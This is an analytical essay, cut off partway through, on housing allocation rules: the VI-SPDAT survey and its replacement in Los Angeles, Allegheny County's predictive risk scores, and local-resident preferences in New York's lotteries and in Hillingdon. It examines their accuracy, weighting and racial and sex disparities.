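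Keeping the scoring secret could also discourage gaming. Most answers are self-reports about private matters, and staff have few ways to check them. If everyone in a shelter knew that a drinking problem was worth a point, or two for someone who also had physical and mental health problems, some people would claim to have one and move ahead of those who answered honestly.

But the authority could not hide the scoring from case managers, because they had to add up the points. Secrecy therefore did nothing to stop the kind of gaming Montoya described. It mainly kept information from clients, who had to rely on their case managers to tell them that an answer mattered or that they could retake the survey.

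This secrecy harmed clients. One told Rice and colleagues that they had not realised they were being assessed. Someone in that position has little reason to tell a stranger about an addiction or a rape, so secrecy may have made the scores less accurate. Jones could not challenge a score that nobody would explain to her. People who learned about the scoring from friends or a helpful worker had an advantage over those who did not.

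Without publishing the points, the authority could have told clients that their answers affected their chance of a home, that admitting to drug use would not count against them, and that they could ask for another assessment. Clients would then have had more reason to exaggerate, so staff would have needed to check some answers against medical or jail records. This would probably still have been better, because so many people seem to have understated their problems.

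### Nineteen questions

In December 2018 a committee examining racism in Los Angeles's homelessness system recommended research into whether the survey disadvantaged Black people. The survey's makers, Community Solutions and OrgCode, also had doubts. In 2016 Community Solutions had warned against "the Robot Trap", the belief that a score could replace human judgement. In December 2020 OrgCode told areas to phase out the survey, citing concerns about race and the way many areas had used it.

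In 2020, Rice and colleagues began work on a replacement survey for single adults. They trained a model to choose questions and weights that would predict the five kinds of event, then adjusted it to reduce the racial gaps. The model needed only nine questions. An advisory board made up mostly of people who had been homeless thought that these nine left out important parts of people's lives, and so did a group of officials and funders, so the final version has 19 questions.

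| | Accuracy (guessing = 50%) | Gap for Black people | Gap for Latino people |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI-SPDAT | 54% | 5.9 points | 3.2 points |
| Revised survey | 60% | 0.7 points | 0.2 points |

The researchers gave up some accuracy to narrow the gaps. A version built for accuracy alone reached 64%. Both versions had low accuracy. A model that also used about 100 details from people's records reached 83%. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has replaced the survey with predictions from records.

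The advisory board also rewrote questions that were confusing or upsetting, and added assurances that answering "yes" would not lead to punishment. Case managers should now wait to give the survey until a client trusts them, find a private room and offer breaks. This would help someone like Dana, though a person who never sees the same worker twice might wait a long time for a score.

Under the new weights, most questions are worth one point, but being held by the police for more than 24 hours in the past six months is worth five. Being held may predict another arrest or a hospital visit well, but many people would not regard it as five times as important as a serious physical illness. The researchers suggested flagging people who score 17 or more out of 26, about 5% of those assessed, as a priority for supportive housing. Someone who has not been held and does not need housing for people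 with HIV (worth two points) would have to score 17 of the remaining 19 points.

The accuracy figures also come from answers to the old questions. If the new wording and greater trust lead people to disclose more, scores will rise and the weights may no longer fit. In a pilot with 49 clients, nearly all were comfortable with the process, but the pilot did not test whether the new answers predicted anything.

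### From a ranking to a threshold

The Los Angeles City Council responded to The Markup's investigation by voting unanimously for a reform plan. The authority missed the April 2023 deadline, but within a year of The Markup's first article it had changed how it used the old score. Matchers no longer had to start with people who scored 17. Anyone who scored 8 or more could get priority, depending on other factors, such as whether they were already in a housing programme and had the documents needed to move in.

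In Rice and colleagues' data, more than 60% of people passed this threshold. Since there were homes for only a fraction of them, the other factors now largely determined who got one. The change left much less reason to raise a score from 14 to 17, but more reason to raise one from 7 to 8.

Asking for documents helps to fill homes quickly, because a home can stand empty for weeks if the first person on the list has no identity card and a case manager has to help them get one. But people who sleep outside easily lose their papers, and those without a case manager will struggle to replace them. The requirements differ between programmes, and LAHSA's notice *Clarification* (2023) points out that some accept people without legal immigration status.

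Los Angeles City Council members were still worried about empty homes. In a July 2025 motion, they asked how the score threshold affected vacancies and whether recently lowering it had filled homes faster (Los Angeles City Council, 2025). By December, a council committee was also asking whether HUD's rules required the kind of vulnerability ranking that Los Angeles had built (Los Angeles City Council, 2025).

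### Who runs the list in late 2026

The 19-question survey is now in use as the Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool. It replaces the VI-SPDAT for adults, according to *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026), a flyer from LA County Homeless Services and Housing for staff training in April 2026.

The authority that commissioned it is losing control of the system. HUD announced on 11 June 2026 that it would suspend all funding to the authority and the Los Angeles Continuum of Care, according to LAHSA's website. *LA County Successfully Completes Transition of County Funded Homeless Services Contracts* (LA County Homeless Services and Housing, 2026) reports that a new county department took over county-funded programmes on 1 July. In September the authority gave up its federal roles amid accusations of mismanagement from the Trump administration and local leaders (Schrank,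 *LA regional homeless authority bows out of federal roles*, 2026). Members of the Continuum voted on 26 October to put the county in charge of coordinated entry and its database.

The city had sought those roles because it wanted more say over who gets into its housing, according to MyNewsLA's *LA Region Homeless Entity Awards LA County as Data Lead* (2026). It settled for a data-sharing agreement. A tentative deal with the county would also let the city place people in the supportive housing it funds, Newsroom America reported, citing the mayor's office.

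There may also be fewer permanent homes to allocate. LAist reports that, while preparing a new application for federal money, the authority was working with some providers to turn permanent supportive housing into temporary accommodation.

Other areas have made different choices. Santa Clara County was still updating its VI-SPDAT in September 2025, according to Bitfocus' *Newsletter September 2025* (2025). Seattle stopped using the survey to set priorities in 2020 and at first relied on medical records to find people at high risk from COVID-19. Since 2023 it has given priority to people who report the longest current spell of homelessness, a rule that is much easier to explain. But KCRHA's *Coordinated Entry Assessments* (2025), a presentation by the regional homelessness authority, lists problems with that rule too: it is inequitable, relies on self-reporting and reflects other known risks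 poorly.

Los Angeles County's flyer says the new score can help connect people to "the appropriate level of services and the right type of housing". Rice and colleagues had warned against this use. Their survey estimates who is most likely to come to harm, but someone at high risk may do well with a temporary subsidy, while someone at lower risk may need permanent support. The new survey is also only for adults, although The Markup found the widest racial gaps among young people.

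## Allegheny County: predicted harm as a measure of need

The VI-SPDAT depended on what people were willing to disclose. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, already had much of the information the survey asked for. Its Department of Human Services (DHS) keeps linked records of residents' contact with hospitals, jails, courts, shelters and child welfare services. Since August 2020, the county's Allegheny Housing Assessment has used these records to predict which homeless people will come to harm over the next year if they stay homeless. People with the highest predicted risk generally get priority for supportive housing or for rapid rehousing, a temporary rent subsidy with help finding a home.

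### How the score works

The Centre for Social Data Analytics at Auckland University of Technology built the first version for the county and describes it in *Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (2020). In 2019 the county assessed more than 2,000 households for about 800 vacancies. The survey took up to 45 minutes, and many people with a jail record told the interviewer they had never been in jail.

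The new software pulls about 370 facts about a person from the county's records, such as months spent in jail or days in mental health care. It does not use race. Three statistical models use the facts to estimate the probability that, within 12 months, the person will be booked into jail, spend at least one night as a psychiatric inpatient, or visit an emergency room four or more times. For each harm, the software ranks people from 1 to 20, with about 5% of them at each rank, and converts the rank into points.

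| Rank for one harm | Points |
|---|---|
| 20 | 5 |
| 18–19 | 4 |
| 15–17 | 3 |
| 10–14 | 2 |
| 5–9 | 1 |
| 1–4 | 0 |

Someone who ranks 20 for jail, 12 for emergency rooms and 6 for psychiatric care gets 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 points out of 15. The software then sorts the totals into ten equal groups to give everyone a final score from 1 to 10.

The score is only one factor in who gets a home. Under the original rules, staff combined it with other facts, such as long-term homelessness or military service, to put people into four priority groups. A vacancy went to whoever had waited longest in the highest group.

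The centre compared the new score with the survey using the *AUC* (area under the curve), the same measure of accuracy the Los Angeles researchers used. The AUC is how often someone who later suffers a harm has a higher score than someone who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For psychiatric stays, the AUC was 0.83 for the new score and 0.59 for the survey. The figures were 0.79 and 0.57 for frequent emergency visits, and 0.71 and 0.57 for jail. The comparison somewhat favours the new score, because it was built to predict exactly these events and the survey was not.

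### Which harms count as need

The centre considered several other harms before settling on these three. It decided against predicting death because only 1.5% of adults in the data died within a year of their assessment, too few to train a model on, and because it was unclear how staff would explain such a prediction to the person concerned. It used deaths as a check instead. People in the top tenth for predicted emergency visits were about two and a half times as likely to die as everyone else.

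A fourth model predicted contact with addiction services. The centre dropped it, partly because people with high scores were not clearly more likely to die, and partly because someone who seeks treatment has a problem but is getting help with it. The harms it kept are similarly ambiguous. Someone who goes to the emergency room four times is probably in poor health but is able to get there. The centre acknowledged that people without transport may be worse off and go less often.

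The centre also built three models to predict homelessness itself, but the county's records cover only homeless people who use a shelter or meet an outreach worker. The models had AUCs between 0.66 and 0.72, and the people they ranked highest seemed no more likely to die than others, and possibly less. The centre concluded that people with long shelter records were probably not the ones in most danger, and left homelessness out. The evidence for this was weak. For two of the models, the risk of death among top-ranked people was estimated at 0.58 times that of everyone else, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.23 to 1.42, so the true risk could have been higher. The comparison may also have been biased, because people had to stay alive for months to build up a long shelter record.

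Someone then had to decide how much each harm should count. A single model that predicted any of the three would have favoured people at risk of frequent emergency visits, because these are more common than the other two harms. Ranking people separately for each harm avoids this, but it gives someone in the top 5% for risk of jail the same priority as someone in the top 5% for risk of psychiatric admission. Many people would not consider these equally good reasons to give someone a home, and a jail booking depends partly on how the police behave.

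The score also measures risk, which is different from how much a home would help. The department said it wanted to find the people for whom services would avoid the most harm, as quoted in *Algorithmic Impact Assessment of the predictive system for risk of homelessness* (Castillo, Zamorano and colleagues, 2020), an audit by the consultancy Eticas. Suppose Rosa has a 70% chance of a psychiatric stay if she remains homeless and a 65% chance if she gets a home. For Lee, the chances are 40% and 15%. The score puts Rosa first, although a home would do more to keep Lee out of hospital. One can defend this ranking on the grounds that Rosa is worse off, but it does not achieve the department's stated goal.

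### People the records miss

A person who avoids doctors and the police leaves few records, so the models may rate them as low risk. Castillo and colleagues compare this to the hospital model that used the cost of care as a proxy.

Health records are also incomplete for people who are not on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The county cannot see care that private insurers pay for, so for an update in 2025 it trained its two health models only on people enrolled in Medicaid. This excluded about 24% of the assessments from training, although those people still get a score. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), the report on that update, cites the Medicaid group's close similarity to the full group in race, sex and disability as reassurance. This similarity doesn't show that a person outside Medicaid who has no recorded hospital visits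 is healthy.

Domestic violence is not among the predicted harms either, because the records lack a suitable measure of it. Staff ask about it separately, and the county has homes set aside for survivors.

When the county has too little data on someone, staff use a fallback survey. It consists of the VI-SPDAT questions that best predicted the three harms, minus 39 that staff disliked asking or found repetitive. Staff must use it if someone's county record is less than 90 days old, if they have not lived consistently in the county, or if they are fleeing domestic violence. The person keeps the higher of the two scores.

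This rule protects people whose records understate their risk, but it also gives them a second chance at a high score. If each method gives a 10 to one person in ten and the two scores are unrelated, someone scored by both methods has a 1 − 0.9² = 19% chance of at least one 10, compared with 10% for someone scored by only one. The real scores do seem to be unrelated, since Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, found no correlation between them among people who had both.

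### What clients, workers and auditors objected to

In early 2020, before the launch, DHS held five focus groups with 29 people living in shelters. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Report on Client Focus Groups* (2020), participants generally preferred the new method because the survey was long and made them repeat painful stories to a stranger. But they wanted a way to check their records, and they worried that the model would make assumptions about them. One participant said that people go to hospital for different reasons, sometimes just for shelter, and that the data may not show why.

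The county replied that clients could view their records through an online portal and report mistakes. That would help with a wrong entry, but a correct record of a hospital visit would not show that someone went there to keep warm. For such cases the county relies on its staff, who can request a discussion of any client whose score does not match what that client has told them. Clients cannot opt out, and Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) explains that the county uses the score wherever it has enough data.

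Kuo and colleagues (2023) studied what frontline workers and unhoused people thought of AI in homeless services. Cheng and colleagues cite two concerns from that work: records may misrepresent people's past circumstances and urgent needs, and the predicted events may not capture how people experience homelessness. The county has done more about the first concern. It monitors its data for errors, and since 2025 it has withheld scores when the data or the results change unusually. Better monitoring cannot resolve the second concern, which is about the county's choice of harms to predict.

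Castillo and colleagues completed their audit before the launch and found few problems, but the models missed women more often than men. Among single women who went on to have a psychiatric stay, the models had failed to identify 54% as high-risk, compared with 41% of single men. For frequent emergency visits, the figures were 57% and 41%. The auditors treated a difference as problematic only if one group's rate was more than 50% higher than the other's, and the women's rate for emergency visits was 39% higher than the men's. They rated the risk to women as medium and told the county to monitor it closely. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny County Department of Human Services’ Response to Eticas’ report* (2020) and the auditors both call the problem "slight", which seems too mild for these numbers.

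The auditors also advised the county to rebuild its models at least once a year. The county updated them in November 2020 and did not update them again until August 2025.

### Service rates before and after the switch

The county hoped the new score would reduce the disadvantage the VI-SPDAT had created for Black people. Cheng and colleagues tested whether it did, using 6,542 assessments of single Black and white adults from January 2018 to March 2022, about two-thirds from before the switch. They counted an assessment as served if a housing programme later enrolled the person, although enrolment does not guarantee a home.

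| | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---|---|
| Served, before the switch | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Served, after the switch | 19.5% | 23.3% |
| Assessed with the fallback survey, after the switch | 11.8% | 24.5% |
| Served, among clients who went through the fallback survey | 15.4% | 30.0% |

After the switch, Black and white clients had similar scores from the records, averaging 7.1 and 6.6 respectively. The county's decisions followed the new score, as intended, and each extra point was associated with about one-third higher odds of enrolment. White clients were still about 1.2 times as likely as Black clients to be served.

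By a rough calculation from Cheng and colleagues' figures, the fallback survey accounts for more than half of the remaining gap. The county had expected to lack data in fewer than 10% of cases, but staff used the survey for about 18% of these clients. They used it twice as often for white clients as for Black clients, partly because the county had less data on white clients. Among clients assessed without the survey, the same calculation gives service rates of about 20% for Black clients and 21% or 22% for white clients.

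That does not mean the survey was biased, because white clients were also more likely to have a disability or a long history of homelessness, both of which affect who qualifies for a home. When Cheng and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the racial gap among people who had taken the fallback survey was no longer statistically significant. The estimated gap shrank only a little and mainly became less certain, because the group contained just 399 assessments.

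The change was much smaller than in a simulation the centre ran before the launch. The simulation allocated 415 homes for single adults and young people, first by the survey and then by the new score, and Black people's share rose from 31% to 49%. In Cheng and colleagues' data, Black clients' share of enrolments was about 46% before the switch and 47% after it. The two studies cover somewhat different people, but the simulation seems to have greatly underestimated how many Black people were already getting into housing programmes under the old system, and so greatly overestimated the improvement.

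Cheng and colleagues could compare the county only with its own past, because they had no similar county that had kept the survey. The pandemic began a few months before the switch, and the county was already changing its programmes to get people off the streets. This may explain why service rates rose for both groups. The study also cannot rule out that the new score reduced the racial gap. Among people with scores of 9 or 10, the gap appeared to close, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish this from no change. The study leaves out families and does not examine whether the county housed the people who would benefit most. Rhema Vaithianathan, one of its authors, led the tool's development, although the findings are not favourable to the tool.

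### Half the weight for homelessness

The 2025 update addressed a different weakness. Allegheny County DHS reports that the old score had an AUC of 0.54 for homelessness, which the department defines as using a shelter or having contact with street outreach within a year. For five years, the county had used a score that barely predicted who would be homeless the following year to prioritize people for housing. The county added a fourth model to predict homelessness and gave it half of the total weight.

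| Harm | AUC of old score | AUC of updated score |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric stay | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Frequent emergency visits | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Jail booking | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Homelessness | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The old score's 0.66 for psychiatric stays is also well below the 0.83 the centre reported in 2020, though the two tests used different data and slightly different versions of the score.

The original three harms are still worth up to 5 points each, but homelessness is now worth up to 15. Suppose Denise ranks 20 for each of the original harms and 7 for homelessness, while Carl ranks 7 for each of the original harms and 20 for homelessness.

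| | Denise | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Three original harms | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| **Total in 2020** | **15** | **3** |
| Homelessness | 3 | 15 |
| **Total since 2025** | **18** | **18** |

Denise used to be far ahead of Carl and is now level with him. If the county had added homelessness as a fourth harm with the same weight as the others, she would have had 16 points and he 8. Whether the two count as equally needy therefore depends on the weight of one half, and the report does not explain why the county chose that figure.

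The county does explain why homelessness should count, citing evidence that supportive housing and rapid rehousing effectively eliminate the risk of future homelessness. If so, the problem with Rosa and Lee does not arise for homelessness, because when a home brings everyone's risk close to zero, the people at highest risk also gain the most. This effect is partly a matter of definition, because the county does not count people in these programmes as homeless.

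The new homelessness model has an AUC of 0.71 on its own, no better than the best of those the centre rejected in 2020. But the county now has some evidence against the centre's earlier worry that such a model would favour people in less danger. Among people who score 8 to 10 on the updated version, 4.4% die within the period studied, compared with 4.5% of those who score 8 to 10 on the old one.

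Allegheny County DHS describes the fallback survey as still based on the original three harms, and the survey's AUC for homelessness is only 0.55. The county now measures need in two ways, depending on how much it knows about someone.

### Fewer women at the top

The new weight moved priority from women to men. Women's share of single adults with the top score fell from 30% to 23%, and their share of families with scores of 7 or more fell from 83% to 71%. Allegheny County DHS's *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services* reports that women's share of everyone with the top score fell from 34% to 24%. The racial mix changed little, with Black people's share of top-scoring single adults rising from 52% to 53%.

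The January 2026 report concludes that the update "does not substantially shift the allocation of resources". This is reasonable for race but not for sex. If the county fills 100 homes with top-scoring single adults, about 23 will now go to women instead of 30, a fall of nearly a quarter. Just before this conclusion, the report acknowledges that more men and fewer women will get housing.

It attributes the shift to a difference in risk, since 38% of men and 26% of women were homeless in the year after their assessment. If these figures are right, housing more men follows from the county's new goal, and keeping women's share constant would mean passing over men at higher risk. But the figures count people as homeless only if they use shelters or meet outreach workers. They leave out a woman who returns to a violent partner or sleeps on a friend's sofa, even if she has nowhere safe to live.

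The definition may also favour people who are in a shelter when the county assesses them. In 2020 the centre left the first two months out of two of its measures, because people already in a shelter could otherwise count as homeless in the future just by finishing their current stay. No such exclusion appears in the 2025 definition.

The auditors had warned in 2020 that the models missed more women than men. The January 2026 report compares the sex of top scorers under the two versions, but it does not give separate error rates for women and men, which would have helped to show whether the problem had got worse.

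### Retraining on people who did not get a home

The county had another problem when it updated the models, because the old score had influenced the data. Suppose 100 people are at high risk and 100 are at low risk. Without help, 60% of the high-risk group and 20% of the low-risk group would return to a shelter. The county houses 80 of the high-risk people and 10 of the low-risk people, and none of those it houses return.

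| | High-risk group | Low-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Housed | 80 | 10 |
| Not housed | 20 | 90 |
| Return to a shelter | 12 | 18 |
| Return rate in the whole group | 12% | 18% |
| Return rate among people not housed | 60% | 20% |

A new model trained on all 200 people would rank the low-risk group higher, because 18% of its members returned to a shelter and only 12% of the high-risk group did. The county would then take priority away from the people it had been helping successfully.

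Training only on the people who did not get a home recovers the correct rates of 60% and 20%. But that leaves 20 high-risk people and 90 low-risk people, so the model would fit the low-risk group best, when the county most needs accurate predictions for the other. The usual remedy is to give each remaining person a weight of

*1 ÷ (1 − p)*

where *p* is the probability that the county would have housed someone like them. The high-risk people each get a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 and the low-risk people a weight of about 1.1, so each group counts as 100 people again.

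The county used this method, known as inverse propensity score weighting. To estimate *p*, it trained another model on 27,709 past assessments, about 13% of which had led to a home. The model used each person's score, how long they had been homeless, whether they belonged to a priority group and which caseworker had assessed them.

The method assumes that people who got a home would have fared the same without one as people with the same recorded characteristics who didn't get one. This may not be true. According to Cheng and colleagues, the county removes people from its waiting list if staff can't reach them for 45 days and they are not in a shelter or an outreach programme. Some of them may have moved away or found somewhere to live. If so, the records will contain few later harms for them, and the model may underestimate the risk for similar people who stay.

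The results were encouraging in an early test, in which the county applied both versions to assessments from March to May 2025. Of the people who scored 10 on the updated model, 19.0% used a shelter or had contact with street outreach within two weeks, compared with 15.2% of those who scored 10 on the old one and 8.3% of everyone assessed. But two weeks is a short period, and many of these people may already have been in a shelter.

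### Housing the people likely to stay longest

The county has also studied what would happen if it chose people only by how long they were likely to stay in a shelter. Allegheny County DHS's *Predicting and Reducing Homelessness in Allegheny County* reports that most people who enter a shelter leave on their own within weeks. Housing someone who was about to leave anyway prevents little homelessness.

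Federal criteria prioritise people who have a disability and have been homeless for a long time. Suppose one such person has been homeless for a year but will leave the shelter in 20 days, while another arrived last week and will stay for 200. The criteria favour the first person, but housing the second would prevent ten times as many days in the shelter.

The county built a model that predicts whether someone entering a shelter will stay for a long time. The county estimates that housing the people at highest risk would prevent about 2.4 times more shelter days per home than housing the average resident, and 120% more than following the federal criteria. If this is right, the county could substantially reduce homelessness without adding homes, which matters because its supportive housing fell from 1,810 beds in January 2020 to 1,167 in January 2025.

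These are estimates from past records, since the county has not run a trial. Just over 40% of the people the model puts at highest risk go on to be homeless for an extended period. That is more than three times the usual rate, but the prediction is still wrong for more than half of this group.

Counting shelter days also changes who counts as in need. A person who sleeps outside because they are afraid of shelters has no shelter days to prevent. Denise, who is very likely to end up in hospital and in jail but unlikely to need a shelter for long, would lose the priority she still has under the current score.

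## New York and Hillingdon: preference for local residents in housing

Many cities consider need when they allocate scarce housing, but they also hold that a district's own residents should come first. New York used to reserve half the homes in new affordable buildings for people who already lived nearby, and Hillingdon, a borough in west London, required ten years' residence from most people who wanted social housing. Neither rule mentioned race, but people who lost out under each one argued in court that it discriminated by race.

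### How New York's lottery works

New York City gives private developers tax breaks, loans or permission to build more, and in return they let some of their flats at below-market rents. More than 10,000 households found homes through the city's lotteries in 2024, according to NYC HDC's *The City Builds on Progress to Get New Yorkers Housed Faster*, a notice from the city's Housing Development Corporation. The steps are as follows, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Noel v. City Of New York*, a 2023 ruling:

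1. Households apply for a building online or on paper, giving their size, income and address.
2. When applications close, the system gives each one a random number.
3. The developer works through the applications in order of number, but fills the reserves first. The earliest are for people with disabilities (7% of homes), followed by the one for people who live in the same community district. The city has 59 of these districts.
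4. Each type of home has a set number of bedrooms and a permitted range of incomes and household sizes. If a suitable home is left when the developer reaches a household, the household must bring documents to an interview to prove that it qualifies.
5. Households that are still waiting, including locals, compete for the remaining homes in order of number. New Yorkers come before people from outside the city.

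New York called its reserve for local residents *community preference*. The policy set aside 30% of homes from about 1988 and 50% from 2002, and it applied only the first time a home was let.

As in Boston's schools, the reserved places were filled first, but here the reserve made a large difference because locals were a small share of applicants. *Expert Report of Professor Andrew A Beveridge* (2019) analysed 168 lotteries, in which more than 700,000 households made 7.2 million applications for 10,245 homes. In districts with a white majority, about 1.5% of local applications succeeded, compared with 0.05% of those from elsewhere. In majority-Black districts, local applications were about twelve times as likely to succeed as others.

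Locals could also take all the available homes of one type before the developer reached anyone else. Beveridge found 61 types, totaling 565 homes, in which at least five homes went to locals through the reserve and none went to outsiders, apart from any in the disability reserve. A family that qualified only for one of these types had no real chance unless it lived in the district or had a disability.

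### Why the city favoured locals

New York City told the court that the reserve helped low-income residents stay in neighbourhoods where rents were rising. It also made building easier, because residents who feared that new developments would push up rents were less likely to object if half the affordable homes would go to them. The City (2024) reports testimony from many officials that neighbourhoods would be less likely to agree to projects without this promise. According to one account in City Limits, the policy became more attractive as the main worry in New York shifted from abandoned buildings to gentrification.

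The rule was poorly designed to prevent displacement because it didn't depend on how long people had lived in the district or whether they were at risk of losing their homes. Someone who had moved in a month earlier got preference over a family that rising rents had driven out at the same time. Matthew Murphy, a city housing official who wanted to start building a case for the policy, admitted in an email that "we don't have good metrics to show that displacement is occurring".

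Any local address was enough to qualify for the preference (Atlantic Yards Report, *Lotteries for NYC-sponsored affordable units will now assign 20% of spots*, 2024). This gave applicants a reason to borrow a relative's address, but it is not known whether many did.

The argument about consent is stronger. If the promise wins approval for a building of 100 homes that neighbours would otherwise have blocked, outsiders get about 50 homes instead of none. But some residents may have objected to who would move in. Murphy testified that racial change probably made people in some neighbourhoods uncomfortable, and that they opposed new housing because they associated it with that change. If so, the city was winning their consent by limiting how many outsiders could move in.

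It is also unclear how many people wanted to stay in their own district. Only 7% of applicants applied solely within their own area, according to the plaintiffs' press release (PR Newswire, 2019). This is weak evidence that the rest wanted to leave, since anyone desperate for a home has good reason to enter every lottery.

### Two districts

Suppose a city has two new buildings of 100 homes each, one in Ashby and one in Brook. The same 10,000 households apply for both, half of them white and half Black. Of these, 500 live in Ashby (400 white and 100 Black), 500 live in Brook (100 white and 400 Black), and the other 9,000 live elsewhere (4,500 white and 4,500 Black).

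With no reserve, everyone has a 1% chance at each building, and about five of Ashby's homes go to Ashby residents. If the city reserves half of Ashby's homes for locals, about 40 of those 50 go to white households and 10 to Black ones. Locals who miss out have lottery numbers too high to win any of the other 50 homes, so those homes go to the 9,500 outsiders, of whom 4,600 are white and 4,900 Black. About 24 go to white households and 26 to Black ones, bringing the totals to 64 and 36.

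The chances of getting a home in the Ashby building are as follows:

| Share reserved for locals | Ashby residents | Everyone else | All white applicants | All Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 15% | 3.0% | 0.9% | 1.06% | 0.94% |
| 20% | 4.0% | 0.8% | 1.09% | 0.91% |
| 50% | 10.0% | 0.5% | 1.28% | 0.72% |

A Black household in Ashby has the same 10% chance as its white neighbours. The racial gap arises because few Black applicants live there. Cutting the share of homes reserved for locals from 50% to 20% removes about two-thirds of the gap. Reserving 5% would have no effect, because locals would win that many homes anyway.

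In Brook, the figures for white and Black applicants are reversed. Across both buildings, each group gets 100 homes, as it would with no reserve, but the racial makeup of each building is closer to that of its district. The totals balance only because the city builds equally in both districts. If it built only in Ashby, Black applicants would get fewer homes than with no reserve.

### The experts' dispute

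Shauna Noel and Emmanuella Senat, two Black New Yorkers who had applied for homes outside their own districts, sued the city in July 2015. They argued that the reserve perpetuated segregation and had a *disparate impact*, meaning that it appeared neutral but disproportionately harmed one group. US housing law allows both claims without proof that anyone meant to discriminate. They also claimed that the city had discriminated on purpose.

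Beveridge, a sociologist and the plaintiffs' expert, compared local applicants with outsiders. In majority-white districts, white households made up 27% of locals and 10% of outsiders, while Black households made up 11% and 34%. In majority-Black districts, Black applicants had the advantage.

The city's expert, the statistician Siskin (2019), objected in *Sur-Reply Expert Report of Bernard R. Siskin, Ph.D* that Beveridge's method did not measure what the reserve changed. If locals and outsiders apply in equal numbers, a 50% reserve changes nothing, as in Boston, but the method would still show a racial effect if the two groups differed in racial makeup.

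Siskin was right about the method, but his example did not resemble New York. In majority-white districts, apparently eligible outsiders outnumbered apparently eligible locals by 24 to one. When the plaintiffs' lawyers put that ratio into his example, he agreed that locals would get 10 of 20 homes with the reserve for locals and one without it. Beveridge (2020) recounts the exchange in *Declaration of Professor Andrew A. Beveridge in Further Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion*.

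Siskin had simulated the 168 lotteries 1,000 times with the reserve and without it. He reported only citywide totals, which Beveridge then broke down by type of district. The table shows how the reserve changed the number of homes each group won:

| | Whole city | Majority-white districts | Majority-Black districts | Majority-Hispanic districts | Majority-Asian district |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
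| White | +15% | +66% | −31% | −34% | −19% |
| Black | −4% | −30% | +17% | −4% | −39% |
| Hispanic | 0% | +2% | −14% | +10% | −26% |
| Asian | −3% | −3% | −29% | −33% | +87% |

Siskin's comparison seems the better measure because it includes homes outside the reserve, which applicants also compete for. Beveridge thought including those homes understated the effect, but the comparison still shows large effects once the districts are separated. The effects did not fully cancel out across the city, with White households gaining 144 homes and Black households losing 141.

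The experts also disagreed about segregation. Siskin used the dissimilarity index, which measures how far the racial mix of each small area differs from that of the whole city. He found that the lotteries reduced segregation overall and that the reserve made only a trivial difference. Beveridge replied that no single policy could move the index much in a city with more than three million homes. He counted moves that made the population more mixed and subtracted those that made it less mixed. For Black and white residents, the lotteries with the reserve produced only 63% as many net integrating moves as they would have without it. Beveridge's measure seems a fairer test of an allocation rule, because the rule can affect only the homes it allocates.

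Neither simulation could test the city's argument about consent, because both assumed that the same buildings would exist without the reserve.

### From a ruling to a number

In 2023 Judge Laura Taylor Swain dismissed the disparate impact claim. The reserve helped every racial group in some locations and hurt it in others, so the plaintiffs had not shown that it disadvantaged Black New Yorkers in particular. She said their argument would have been stronger if they had shown that some districts were more desirable than others. They had chosen not to argue this, insisting that applicants had a right to compete equally wherever they applied.

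That choice probably hurt their case. If Ashby has better schools and safer streets than Brook, an extra chance in Brook does not make up for a lost chance in Ashby. But ranking neighbourhoods would also have been difficult. Siskin found that Black applicants who applied in only one type of district outside their own area were almost as likely to choose majority-Black districts as majority-white ones.

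The judge left the other two claims for a trial, which would have examined whether the city was responding to fear of rising rents or fear of racial change. The two sides settled in January 2024, before the trial took place. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order of Settlement and Dismissal* (2024) lowered the maximum local reserve to 20% for buildings first advertised from April 2024, and to 15% after April 2029. The city paid each plaintiff $100,000 and their lawyers $6.25 million, and admitted no liability.

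The city also gave up the right to ask the court to change the agreement because of displacement or the need to win support for new housing, which had been its main reasons for the policy. It must oppose any attempt by others to raise the limit, and the court will oversee the agreement until at least April 2036.

Under the settlement, if a local resident also qualifies for another reserve, such as the one for disabled people, that person's home counts towards both. So if three local residents take homes reserved for disabled people in a building of 100, the developer holds only 17 more for locals.

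The housing department told Norwood News that it had faced "a serious risk of losing the community preference altogether". The settlement left the law unclear for other cities with similar rules, as Nixon Peabody's *Overview of Noel v. City of New York* (2024) notes.

The 20% limit is now in use. In April 2026, Phipps Houses (2026) advertised a building in Queens that reserved 20% of its units for residents of the local community district. Other reserves have grown, since the settlement does not limit them. In November 2025, a 10% reserve for city employees and military veterans replaced a 5% reserve for city employees alone (NYC HDC, 2025).

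### Ten years in Hillingdon

New York's rule gave a new arrival the same claim as someone who had lived in the district for decades. Hillingdon's rule required ten years' residence, which would be much harder to fake than a current address, but it excluded people who had been unable to stay in one place that long.

With some exceptions, only people who had lived in Hillingdon continuously for at least ten years could join its housing register, the waiting list for social homes. People who had become homeless unintentionally, for example, could join, but the council put them in Band D, the lowest band, according to Garden Court Chambers' *Social Welfare Update* (2019). People in the upper bands were much more likely to get a home, and within those bands the council gave extra priority to households with ten years' residence.

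Three people in the lowest band challenged the rule. Ms Ward, a lone parent with a two-year-old daughter, and Mr McDonagh, a disabled man caring for three disabled children, were Irish Travellers. According to Monckton Chambers' *High Court holds that 10 year residence requirement for social housing*, they argued that many Travellers could not meet the condition because they had lived nomadically for years. Mr Gullu was a Kurdish refugee from Turkey. Asylum seekers cannot choose where they live, so a refugee may have had no chance to live in one borough for ten years.

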